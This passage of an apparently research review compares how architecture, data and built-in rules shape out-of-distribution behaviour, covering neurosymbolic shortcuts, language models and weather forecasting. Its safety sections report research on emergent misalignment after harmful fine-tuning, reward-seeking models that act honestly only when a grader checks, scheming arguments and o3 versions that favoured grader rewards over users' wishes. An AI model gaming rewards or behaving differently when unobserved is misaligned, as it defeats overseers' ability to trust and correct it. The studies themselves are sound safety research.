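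This is the same problem as choosing between rules that fit the same data, but here it affects the meanings of the symbols. A formula from Marconato and colleagues for counting the possible meanings shows that more data may not help. For example, suppose a system learns to read three bits and a rule then outputs whether the number of 1s is odd. There are eight possible inputs, and for each one, four of the eight possible readings give the right output. Even if the training data include every input, 4⁸ = 65,536 ways of reading the inputs fit perfectly, and only one of them is intended.

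Architecture can remove this ambiguity. If the same small network reads each bit separately, it can only read bits correctly, reverse them, always output 0, or always output 1. Reversing all three bits changes an odd number of 1s into an even one, so only the correct reading fits. Marconato and colleagues tested this kind of restriction on digit addition. They trained systems on every combination of digits and kept 30 nearly perfect runs of each design. Without the restriction, shortcuts affected 97% of the DeepProbLog runs and all the Logic Tensor Network runs. They affected none of the runs when the architecture made each system read digits separately.

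### Remedies and their limits

Reading digits separately is not enough when the training data omit many combinations. In another experiment, Marconato and colleagues trained systems on only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, each with two even digits or two odd ones. All the systems read digits separately. The table shows F1 scores out of 100 for the sums and for the digits, averaged over ten runs.

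| Remedy | DeepProbLog: sums | DeepProbLog: digits | Logic Tensor Networks: sums | Logic Tensor Networks: digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 0.1 | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Some digit labels | 84.9 | 0.1 | 98.1 | 0.2 |
| Pressure to use all digits equally | 98.1 | 0.1 | 81.9 | 53.9 |
| Both | 91.9 | 88.0 | 98.2 | 98.6 |
| Both, plus rebuilding the image | 95.4 | 96.2 | 98.1 | 98.5 |

Without a remedy, the Logic Tensor Networks got nearly every sum right but misread nearly every digit. No single remedy solved the problem, although combinations of remedies did for these two designs. For a third design, the best combination reached only 61.5 on the digits.

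Training on several tasks at once can be very effective at preventing shortcuts. In a related experiment, DeepProbLog's digit score was 0.0 when it learned addition alone, 37.6 when it learned multiplication alone and 99.8 when it learned both. But developers need a second task that uses the same concepts and rules out the wrong meanings. Labeling every concept would also prevent shortcuts, but it would require much of the labor that the rules were supposed to save. Rebuilding the image from the concepts discourages a network from giving two digits the same label, but is harder with complex images. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) discusses further limits of reconstruction and concept labels.

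Marconato and colleagues used DeepProbLog on real driving scenes to predict actions, such as stopping or turning, from 21 concepts, such as whether the road was clear. The solver guaranteed that its outputs obeyed the safety rules, so it never combined "stop" with "move forward". Without concept labels, the system scored 71.4 on actions but only 39.4 on concepts. Adding labels raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2.

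A developer who looked only at actions would also miss how much the runs varied. Across ten runs without labels, the standard deviation was 0.1 points for the action score and 6.2 for the concept score. Runs that looked interchangeable on the original task could therefore behave differently under a new set of rules. With labels, the standard deviation of the concept score fell to 0.1.

A developer may be able to find some shortcuts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces them to symmetries in the rules, such as two digits that can be swapped without breaking any constraint, and treats the search for them as a logic problem. General assurance is harder to get. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), a review, includes an impossibility result on bounding the risk of shortcuts. Stein and colleagues' approach avoids one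 cause of shortcuts, because its foundation model doesn't learn concepts from the program's answers. But Marra, Genevès and colleagues warn in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) that concepts taken from pretrained models may carry over those models' conceptual errors.

### When the rules do not fit

Even if a network has learned the right concepts, the rules may be incomplete. In the CLUTRR problem about Benjamin and Timothy, the foundation model extracted the correct relations, but the program lacked the rules to derive an answer from them. Scallop succeeded because its network had learned a false fact that compensated for the missing rules. Training a network through an incomplete program can therefore reward it for extracting false facts from its input.

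When a rule or fact is missing, a logic engine can stop and report the gap, which makes its behavior easier to forecast. To conclude that Kyoto is in Asia, it needs the facts that Kyoto is in Japan and that Japan is in Asia. If the first fact is missing, the engine gives no answer, and a person can supply it. A neural network usually produces an answer anyway. Rocha and colleagues note that the engine also abstains in cases where a network's guess would have been right, so abstaining is useful only if the surrounding system can handle "unknown".

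A wrong rule produces no such warning, because the solver applies it as exactly as a correct one. Marra and colleagues write that incorrect or overly strict constraints can worsen performance. They also note that verified safety envelopes, which check a system's actions against formal rules, offer guarantees that depend on assumptions about perception and the environment. Both are likely to change when the system meets unfamiliar inputs.

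Exact reasoning can also require a lot of computation. Forty images of digits can be read in 10⁴⁰ different ways. Addition can avoid listing them all by working one column at a time, but many other sets of rules lack this structure, and no efficient general method is known. *DeepProofLog* (Jiao, Castellano Ontiveros and colleagues, 2025) handles larger problems by training a network to choose the steps of a proof. When there are too many possible steps to cover, the network learns from a sample of proofs and its choices are only approximately the best, so the reasoning itself then relies on a learned approximation.

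Marra and colleagues (2026) still describe better OOD generalization as a hypothesis. They cite encouraging results in structured settings, where systems generalized to larger sorting and graph problems, longer digit sequences, and Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more disks. In all these cases, the problems grew but the rules stayed valid. Researchers have not yet established how much the benefit depends on the rules remaining valid in a new setting, or when guarantees for separate components extend to a whole system.

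## Large language models: architecture, data and forecasts from internal measurements

A large language model has few parts that a developer can examine separately, unlike a neurosymbolic system, which may have a digit reader and an addition program. The language model learns almost everything it does from data, and there is evidence that even a very different architecture barely changes the result.

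### Two architectures, nearly the same curve

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers such as Llama with Mamba, a state-space model. A transformer can access every earlier token, while Mamba processes tokens in order and compresses them into a state of fixed size.

The comparison uses loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 1/10 gives 2.30. The researchers collected more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. For each one they compared the loss on general text with the loss on the correct answers to test questions about science and common sense. The checkpoints from any one training setup lay close to a curve:

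test loss ≈ K × (text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses the setup can reach on the two kinds of material, and K and κ are fitted numbers. Anyone who knows the curve can forecast a model's test loss from its text loss.

Changing the training data moved the curve a lot. With the same data and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), changing the architecture moved it only slightly. Model size, context length and optimizer settings made almost no difference. The table shows average test losses for models of about 420 million parameters after about 8 billion tokens of training.

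| Training data | Mamba | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.88 | 4.04 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | 4.70 | 4.68 |
| C4 | 4.75 | 4.78 |

Switching architectures changed the loss by at most 0.16, while switching data changed it by up to 0.87. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that developers can choose an architecture for efficiency and should focus on the data for good generalization.

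This is good evidence about general-purpose designs but much weaker evidence about explicit structure, because none of the models had built-in trees, symmetries or exact rules. The researchers doubt that other architectures would much change the curve relating text loss to accuracy on tasks, but they cite a training method that does change it. The method starts with a small model and gradually adds layers based on the ones already trained.

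### Starting weights as a source of bias

Architecture may also matter less when a network starts from weights that already suit its task. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*. They used meta-learning, which trains a network on many small tasks to find starting weights that let it learn the next task from a few examples. They meta-trained 430 models of four types: plain fully connected networks, image-processing networks, LSTMs and transformers.

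In one task, the networks had to learn a concept such as "red and big" from ten labeled examples of objects that differed in color, shape, size and pattern. With random starting weights, accuracy after 200 training steps ranged from 77.5% to 85.9%, depending on the architecture and on whether the objects were pictures or strings of bits. With meta-learned starting weights, accuracy after one step ranged from 93.5% to 94.7%, so the gap between the highest and lowest results shrank from 8.4 percentage points to 1.2.

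Pretraining also gives a language model starting weights for later training, so it might reduce the differences between architectures in the same way. However, these experiments used small networks, and the new concepts came from the same source as those in meta-training.

The networks did worse when new tasks were less familiar. In another experiment, they had to infer a remainder function, such as the remainder after division by 7, from noisy examples. Their meta-training used only odd divisors. With 20 examples shown as images, the LSTM's mean squared error was 0.12 for odd divisors and 0.87 for even ones, while the transformer's was 0.88 and 2.48. Giving the LSTM 100 examples raised its error on even divisors to 1.30. Bencomo and colleagues report that every architecture did badly on tasks far from its meta-training. Learned starting weights therefore made the architectures behave alike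 mainly on familiar kinds of task, where safety forecasts are least needed.

### Limits that survive pretraining

Theorists have found tasks on which small transformers fail when the input gets longer. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked whether pretraining on enormous amounts of text removes these limits. They used C-RASP, the counting language for forecasting length generalization, to identify which tasks a transformer should still be able to do on longer inputs.

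In a typical task, the model receives a list and a query symbol and must return a neighbor of that symbol. For the list "k 4 b 7 b 2" and the query "b", the symbol after the first b is 7 and the symbol after the last is 2. C-RASP can express finding the first occurrence but not the last. It does not distinguish left neighbors from right ones, so returning either one should be equally hard.

Pretrained Llama and Qwen models with up to 70 billion parameters were consistently better at returning the symbol to the right than the one to the left, and better at copying a list forward than backward. In a realistic task, Llama 3 models listed a series of software changes almost perfectly in the order given, but made more mistakes in reverse order.

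The researchers traced the difference to two kinds of attention head, the units that perform a layer's attention step. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token after it, while an anti-induction head copies the token before that occurrence. When the researchers disabled the induction heads, forward copying collapsed and backward copying hardly changed. Disabling the anti-induction heads had the opposite effect. Pretraining had made the induction heads stronger, probably because ordinary text gives more practice in continuing sequences than in reversing them.

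Fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) removed this difference but not the limits predicted from C-RASP. The researchers fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters on lists of up to 100 symbols and tested it on lists of 101 to 200. Its accuracy stayed perfect on every task that C-RASP can express and fell on all the others. A theory of the architecture therefore separated the weaknesses that training could repair from those that remained. The evidence comes from one fairly old model, and only from runs that had fitted their training data.

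Larger models showed the same limit when copying text. They copied passages from recent research papers perfectly but made mistakes in 500-token paragraphs of randomized mock Latin. Nearly all the mistakes began at an ambiguous token, one followed by different tokens in different parts of the text. If "dolor" comes before "sit" in one line and before "amet" in another, the model may continue from the wrong line. A developer can list the ambiguous tokens in advance but can't tell which of them will cause an error, because the researchers found no further pattern. They suggest having an ordinary program do the copying when every character matters, as in a DNA sequence.

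### What an average loss leaves out

Two architectures can have almost the same average loss and still fail on different tasks. Transformers and state-space models fell on the same curve in the loss experiments, but a 2024 paper by Jelassi and colleagues, cited by Veitsman and colleagues, found that transformers are better at copying.

Average loss can hide rare but dangerous behavior. Suppose two models make identical predictions except on one token in 100,000, and that token determines whether the model does something harmful. One model gives the safe token a probability of 99% and the other gives it 1%. Their losses on that token differ by ln 99, or about 4.6. Averaged over all 100,000 tokens, the difference is only 0.000046. The losses of Llama and Mamba differed by 0.02 when they were trained on the Pile, which is more than 400 times as much and still counted as a close match.

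Models with the same average loss can differ even on common questions. After training on FineWeb-Edu, Mamba and Llama both had a loss of 2.90 on new text from that collection, but on a set of easy science questions, Mamba's loss was 5.27 and Llama's was 5.73. Loss can also be a poor guide to whether a model answers correctly. On a harder set of science questions, Mamba's loss followed the curve closely, but its accuracy never rose above chance. Mayilvahanan and colleagues leave open whether models on the same curve also behave alike.

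### Predicting a rule from attention patterns

When neither a model's design nor its average loss predicts its behavior, developers can still examine the trained model. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a transformer's attention on familiar inputs indicates which rule it will follow on unfamiliar ones.

One experiment trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fitted all the training data. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from left to right, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. The test strings, such as "())(()", had equal numbers of both but broke the nesting rule. A model that accepts them all follows the counting rule, and one that rejects them all follows the nesting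 rule.

Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On the test strings, 66 models accepted everything, 28 rejected at least 90%, and the rest fell in between. Among models with the same design and training settings, changing only the initial weights or only the order of the data could shift the rejection rate by more than 90 percentage points.

Eighteen one-layer models accepted a test string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it if it began with a closing one. They could not have been using this rule on familiar strings, because it gets half of the invalid ones wrong. The researchers suspect that the rule was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. All 18 were trained without weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights toward zero and tends to remove unused mechanisms.

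Architecture influenced which rule the models learned. One-layer transformers never learned the nesting rule, two-layer ones usually leaned toward it, and three-layer ones varied widely. Each LSTM rejected more than 60% of the test strings. But LSTMs that McCoy and colleagues trained to form English questions had followed the linear rule, not the hierarchical one, so an architecture's preference on one task may not carry over to another.

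To make a forecast, the researchers looked at which positions each attention head attended to at the end of a familiar string. Some heads separated the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from the rest. Of the two- and three-layer models with such a head, 96% rejected most of the test strings. The method found only 68% of the models that did so, because some followed the nesting rule without a recognizable head.

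The next table compares three ways of forecasting the behavior of models that were not used to develop the forecasts. Each score is the chance that the method ranks a model that follows the nesting rule above one that does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The attention statistics are simple measures, such as the largest attention weight.

| Information used | Design and settings seen before | New combination of depth and weight decay |
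|---|---|---|
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Bracket-tracking heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |

When earlier models had used the same settings, the settings alone gave the best forecast. For a new combination of settings, they were nearly useless, while the internal measurements kept much of their value. A second experiment removed differences in design by using 79 transformers that formed English questions and differed essentially only in their random seeds. An attention head that focused on the main verb's auxiliary predicted use of the hierarchical rule with a score of 0.76.

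An internal pattern can help predict a behavior without causing it. One type of bracket-tracking head was common in models that followed the nesting rule, but flattening the attention of models with this type of head made them follow the rule more closely. Disabling the corresponding heads in the question-forming models changed almost nothing. A developer could therefore use such a head as a warning sign, but removing it might not fix the problem.

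The method is harder to apply to a large language model. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues knew both candidate rules and could train hundreds of models to check which patterns went with which rule. Nobody has a complete list of the rules that a large model might follow in an unfamiliar situation, and few organizations could afford to train even a handful of copies.

### Forecasting how bad behavior spreads

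Emergent misalignment is an out-of-distribution behavior that matters directly for safety. It occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on a wide range of subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident when models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code gave harmful answers to ordinary remarks unrelated to programming.

Researchers often describe the result as an evil persona. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that it is ordinary generalization and that a developer can forecast where it will appear before fine-tuning begins. Their method has four steps:

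1. Run the original model on the prompts in the harmful dataset and record its internal state, a list of numbers, at the end of each prompt.
2. Average these lists to find the center of the dataset.
3. Record the model's internal state for a new prompt in the same way.
4. Calculate the distance as 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the new list and the center. The distance is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

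The researchers fine-tuned six models of 14 to 32 billion parameters on insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, in 12 combinations. Another model rated the harmfulness of their answers to 822 varied prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. In all 12 settings, answers to prompts closer to the training data tended to be more harmful. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance increased. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07, so the nearby prompts were not simply ones that draw harmful answers from any model.

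These correlations overstate how well the method forecasts a single answer. They use average scores for groups of up to 20 prompts and the layer that gave the best result, although many other layers showed the same pattern. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, predicted scores for individual questions in a related experiment. Internal states recorded before fine-tuning accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation between questions. Their method also needed to train on some of the fine-tuned model's scores to predict the rest.

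How far misalignment spread depended on the format of the training data as well as its content. Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer functions that returned the same advice, and rewrote insecure code as answers to requests for advice. These format changes reduced the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%. A developer who judges a dataset only by how harmful its content is could therefore misjudge its effect.

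Distance failed to predict the effect of changing a prompt's wording but not its meaning. Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question could drastically change how harmful the answers were. The spread across such variations averaged 51 to 74 points, depending on the model, and was almost unrelated to distance. A more detailed measure, fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores, had correlations of 0.33 to 0.75 with the changes caused by added tokens or paraphrasing. But a developer can calculate it only after fine-tuning and testing the model, so it is no longer a forecast. Distance is useful for deciding which subjects to test first, but it can't establish that a particular prompt is safe.

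Knowing where misalignment appears in one model may not help to repair another. Researchers studied two copies of a model with the same architecture and original weights, one fine-tuned on bad medical advice and the other on insecure code. In each copy, they identified a direction in the internal states that was associated with misaligned answers. Removing the medical-advice copy's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code copy's direction from it raised the rate to 15.3%.

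### Goals, values and smooth functions

None of the experiments on trees, stacks, loops, symmetries or exact rules compared architectures by the goals or values the trained systems acquired. Brown and Young's experiment with maze agents came closest, but all the agents used one type of network. The work on expert routing concerns which parts of a model produce safe answers, not which values it learns.

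Belrose and Pope make the most direct argument from a network's inductive bias to its loyalty. They claim that a bias toward slowly varying functions makes sudden treachery unlikely. AISafety.info notes that many architectures have this bias even before training, when their weights are random. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), also by Belrose and Pope, makes a related case in response to a report by the researcher Joe Carlsmith. The report discusses the argument that AIs are likely to become schemers because far more possible goals would lead to scheming than to good behavior. Belrose and Pope reject this reasoning, which has the same weakness as Arvan's argument that reliable alignment is impossible.

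Even if the counting argument is wrong, the functions that training favors may still be unsafe. Suppose x measures how much power a system has, and the system is always honest in training, which covers values from 0 to 0.5. A bias toward smooth functions makes it unlikely that honesty will vanish between 0.50 and 0.51, but honesty could still decline gradually and reach zero at x = 1, which would be just as harmful in the end.

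A system may betray without changing its policy. "Pursue this goal by whatever means work best" is a constant policy, even if it produces honesty while the system is weak and betrayal once it is strong. Training also has to teach language models some sharp distinctions, because a small change in the input often requires an abrupt change in the output. For example, adding "not" to an instruction can reverse what a model should do.

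The experiments on real networks also count against relying on smoothness. The 18 bracket models switched to a different rule as soon as the strings became unfamiliar, and a few random tokens could turn a harmless answer into a harmful one. Neither case involves planned deception, but both show that training can produce abrupt, unintended changes in behavior. A general preference for smooth functions is therefore weak evidence that a particular model will remain honest.

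### How reinforcement learning selects traits

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework to measure which pressures in this process make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computation favors strategies that work in many environments.

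One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what will earn a high reward and does that. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes it from reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. A reward-seeking model might write honest code only because it expects a grader to notice cheating. In training it would look the same as a model that simply does the task, but the two could behave differently when nobody is checking.

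A simplified calculation shows why variety in training environments could matter. Suppose a narrow habit that works in only one environment starts out 1,000 times as strong as reward-seeking, which works everywhere, and each success multiplies a habit's strength by 1.05. After 200 successes in a single environment, both have grown by the same factor, so the narrow habit is still 1,000 times as strong. If the 200 successes are spread evenly over ten environments, each with its own narrow habit, each narrow habit succeeds only 20 times and grows 2.7-fold. Reward-seeking succeeds 200 times and grows about 17,000-fold, which makes it more than six times as strong as any narrow habit.

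*Physics of RL* explores this idea with a toy model. In the model, the less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training has to be for it to take over. The boundary between cases where it takes over and cases where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. A developer who could measure both quantities in a real model might be able to forecast whether reward-seeking would take over.

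Evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught each one that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader rewarded. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the experiment on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. The models and their training differed in many ways, so the two results don't show which difference explains the disagreement.

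Chance may also affect which traits spread. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained the same 2-billion-parameter model 60 times, using its ratings of its own answers as the reward. Every run used the same prompts in the same order, with 30 random seeds for each of two ways of asking for the rating. Some of the models claimed to have human-like feelings, one type professed loyalty to a political party, and others produced strings of hyphenated nonsense. Zhong calls it a toy project, and letting a model set its own reward probably gives small random differences more room to grow than a fixed grader would. Still, a developer could not have predicted from the architecture or the prompts which of these personas a particular run would produce.

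## Weather models with and without built-in physics

Weather forecasting already uses both structured and learned systems. Both kinds forecast the same unfamiliar events, and within days anyone can compare their forecasts with what happened.

### Three designs

A numerical weather model divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and solves physical equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture in short time steps. Scientists approximate processes smaller than a grid cell, such as cloud formation, with formulas tuned to match past weather, so even these models are partly fitted to data. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the leading numerical model. Its high-resolution version, HRES, produces a single forecast. Its ensemble produces 50 forecasts, called members, from slightly different starting states to show the range of possible outcomes.

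A learned weather model is a neural network that receives the state of the atmosphere and outputs the state a few hours later:

x(t + Δt) = M(x(t), θ)

Here x(t) is the atmosphere at time t, θ is the learned weights and Δt is often six hours. Feeding each output back in for 20 six-hour steps gives a five-day forecast. The network contains no physical equations, but it depends on them indirectly. It trains mainly on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a numerical model, and it usually takes its starting state from a numerical forecasting system.

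*Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023) presents NeuralGCM, a hybrid of an equation solver and a neural network. The solver computes the large-scale movement of the air. The network estimates the effects of what the solver leaves out, such as clouds, radiation and rain, separately for each vertical column of air. The model combines the two to advance the forecast. Since the network contributes throughout, the inference-path rule implies that every long forecast inherits the network's limits.

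### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares HRES with three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi. It counts a record whenever the temperature or wind in a grid cell went beyond anything in ERA5 for that place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017, roughly the learned models' training period. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave can account for many heat records.

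Across all weather in 2020, the learned models generally had smaller errors than HRES, except that Pangu-Weather did worse on temperature. On record-breaking weather, HRES beat all three learned models at almost every lead time (how far ahead a forecast is made). The results for 2018 were similar.

The learned models also consistently underestimated record extremes, forecasting hot records too cool, cold records too warm and wind records too weak. The error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. HRES's errors were split more evenly between overestimates and underestimates.

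The average size of a model's errors does not show whether they can be corrected. A model that is always 2°C too low has the same average error as one that is 2°C too high half the time and 2°C too low the other half, but adding 2°C fixes only the first. A model whose forecasts never exceed the old record is harder to correct. If it always predicted half of the margin above the old record, doubling that margin would fix the forecast. But if it always stopped at the old record, a forecaster could not tell whether the record would be broken by a little or by a disastrous amount.

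### Ensembles and the reply on heat

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler et al., 2026) argues that much of this apparent weakness came from how the models were compared. The three learned models were trained to minimize squared error, which rewards forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 10% chance of 42°C and a 90% chance of 36°C, the best forecast by this measure is 36.6°C. It is 5.4°C too low if the extreme occurs and 0.6°C too high if it doesn't, so its average error is zero. Checking only the record days would show a large underestimate, but raising every such forecast to correct this would make the forecasts worse. HRES simulates one possible future instead of an average, so it can reach the extremes.

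Zhang and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They also selected cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast predicted a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still did better, though this set was much smaller.

Wessel and colleagues compared ensemble forecasts of heat over land in 2022. WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2 are learned models that each produce many possible forecasts. The statistical correction adjusts ECMWF's ensemble using the ensemble's errors in 2018 and 2019. In the last column, 1 is ideal and a higher number means the system forecast too few records.

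| System | Records hotter than every member | Records observed for each one forecast |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| ECMWF ensemble, corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 0.97 |

Here the physics-based ensemble had the one-sided error. The correction greatly reduced the number of records it missed entirely, which shows that knowing about a consistent bias can be useful. But the corrected ensemble then forecast too many records, so a correction fitted to all kinds of days did not quite suit the most extreme ones.

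The ranking depends partly on which data the forecasts are judged against. ERA5 showed 622,799 heat records in 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis showed 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The table uses the operational analysis, which the learned models were also trained on. The learned models lost much of their advantage when judged against ERA5, and the numerical ensemble was better at forecasting records at some lead times. The learned models did better than ECMWF's ensemble when judged against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. They entirely missed 50% to 52% of station records, compared with 62% to 63% for the ensemble.

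The earlier result is therefore not good evidence that a learned model needs built-in physics to forecast record heat, since changing what the model was trained to predict may have been enough. However, Wessel and colleagues studied only one variable in one year, and they say their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation. A local record is also a fairly weak test of extrapolation, because a temperature that has never occurred in London may be common in Madrid. According to Physics World, Zhang's team is now also testing learned ensembles.

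### Training without the strongest cyclones

A stricter test controls the model's training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained 25 copies of the learned model FourCastNet, five on each of five versions of the data. They tested the copies on 20 tropical cyclones of Category 5, the strongest class.

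| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Complete | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A quarter removed, keeping all strong cyclones | About the same |
| All Category 3–5 cyclones removed | Much too weak |
| Category 3–5 cyclones removed from the western Pacific or the North Atlantic (two versions) | In between |

A cyclone is stronger when the pressure at its center is lower. The copies trained without strong cyclones had no tropical pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) in their training data. The test storms fell below 970 hPa, but the copies' typical forecasts barely went below 980. If a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in training, the model wrongly predicted that the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, it forecast a moderate hurricane instead of a Category 5 one and gave no sign that the forecast was wrong.

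This failure is dangerous but easy to predict. The errors were consistently in the same direction, and the strongest tropical storm in the training data roughly indicated the strongest storm the models would forecast. Average scores didn't reveal the problem, because all the copies did about equally well on global weather. The copies trained without strong cyclones even predicted the storms' paths about as well as the others.

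The experiment also tested one explanation based on missing physics. In a real cyclone, the inward force from the pressure difference roughly balances the outward forces on the rotating air. FourCastNet's storms broke this balance near the center about equally whether or not the model had trained on strong cyclones. Sun and colleagues conclude that the main problem was the lack of strong cyclones in the training data, and that enforcing the balance might not have helped.

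Whether a training example helped depended on how the storm worked. Strong tropical cyclones from another ocean helped. The training data also still included storms outside the tropics with very low pressures, but these have a different energy source and did not help. Sun and colleagues expect other learned models to share these limits, although they tested only FourCastNet, which is now an old model.

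### NeuralGCM under warmer seas

NeuralGCM's designers hoped that its equation solver would help with unfamiliar conditions. In one test, Kochkov and colleagues trained versions of NeuralGCM and GraphCast, a learned model without such a solver, on data up to 2017 and evaluated them on the next five years. By 2022, GraphCast's accuracy had fallen by a few percent, while NeuralGCM's showed no clear decline.

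In a harder test, researchers raised the sea surface temperature by 1, 2 or 4°C and simulated 34 years of weather. No observations exist for these conditions, so they compared the results with those of CESM, a physics-based climate model. With 1 or 2°C of warming, NeuralGCM reproduced the main expected changes, including extra warming near the poles and high above the tropics, although some tropical winds changed in the opposite direction. With 4°C, its response was unrealistic. The simulated temperature also drifted over time, by about 0.25°C after 34 years in the mildest case.

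Some runs became numerically unstable and never finished. Of the eight runs at each level of warming, six were stable at 1°C, six at 2°C and four at 4°C. Only 22 of 37 runs completed a 40-year simulation with historical sea temperatures, so unfamiliar conditions were not the only cause of instability.

An older hybrid model, described in *Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models* (2018), failed in much the same way. Its neural component, trained on the existing climate, failed when the seas were 4°C warmer. A component trained only on the warmer climate failed at the poles of the existing one, where the air was colder than anything in its training data. The network seemed able to interpolate between climates it had seen but not to extrapolate far beyond them. Kochkov and colleagues suggest training NeuralGCM on simulations of warmer climates and replacing more of its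 learned part with physics.

The inference-path rule correctly flags the learned part as a risk, but an operator could not have used it to predict that the trouble would become severe between 2 and 4°C of warming. The test also does not show whether the solver helped, because the researchers did not run a fully learned model under the same warming.

Missing inputs are another limit that can be seen from a model's design. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends* (2025) notes that NeuralGCM receives no information about greenhouse gases or aerosols, so it can respond to them only through the temperatures and sea ice supplied to it. Simulating past climate well is therefore a necessary but insufficient test, according to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026).

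### Hurricanes in 2025 and 2026

Learned models have become the best predictors of a hurricane's path. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that its model predicts the path and strength of cyclones three days ahead as well, on average, as earlier models did two days ahead. The US weather agency NOAA found that the model's track forecasts for Hurricane Melissa in 2025 were comparable to or slightly better than the official ones, and considerably better than any other model's. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that through September 6 of the 2026 season, the model had the lowest track errors of any forecast, including the official one, in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific.

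A storm's strength is harder to forecast than its track. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested FGN, the type of network behind DeepMind's forecasts, on 41 storms from 2025. For about 90% of them, FGN gave the storm's actual positions a higher probability than ECMWF's ensemble did. But FGN tended to underestimate peak winds, while the ensemble's average error on them was below 10%. ECMWF's own learned model predicted tracks better than its numerical model in 2025 but showed no skill on intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Because such models persistently underestimate storm strength, *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) proposes adjusting their output.

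DeepMind's cyclone model also trained on observations of nearly 5,000 past storms, which may be why it does better on intensity. Its designers say they do not fully understand how it forecasts strength so accurately from such coarse data. Its record is good evidence about storms broadly like past ones, but these seasons did not recreate the conditions of Sun's test, in which the training data contained no comparable storms. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon tracks better than numerical models overall, but not when typhoons made rare sudden turns.

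### The price of relying on physics

A forecaster who used only the numerical model would lose accuracy, warning time and speed. In Wessel and colleagues' comparison, WeatherNext 2 had a 25% lower error score than ECMWF's ensemble on three-day temperature forecasts. Statistical correction lowered the ensemble's error score by 14%, closing more than half of the gap. For cyclones, the forecaster would lose about a day of warning.

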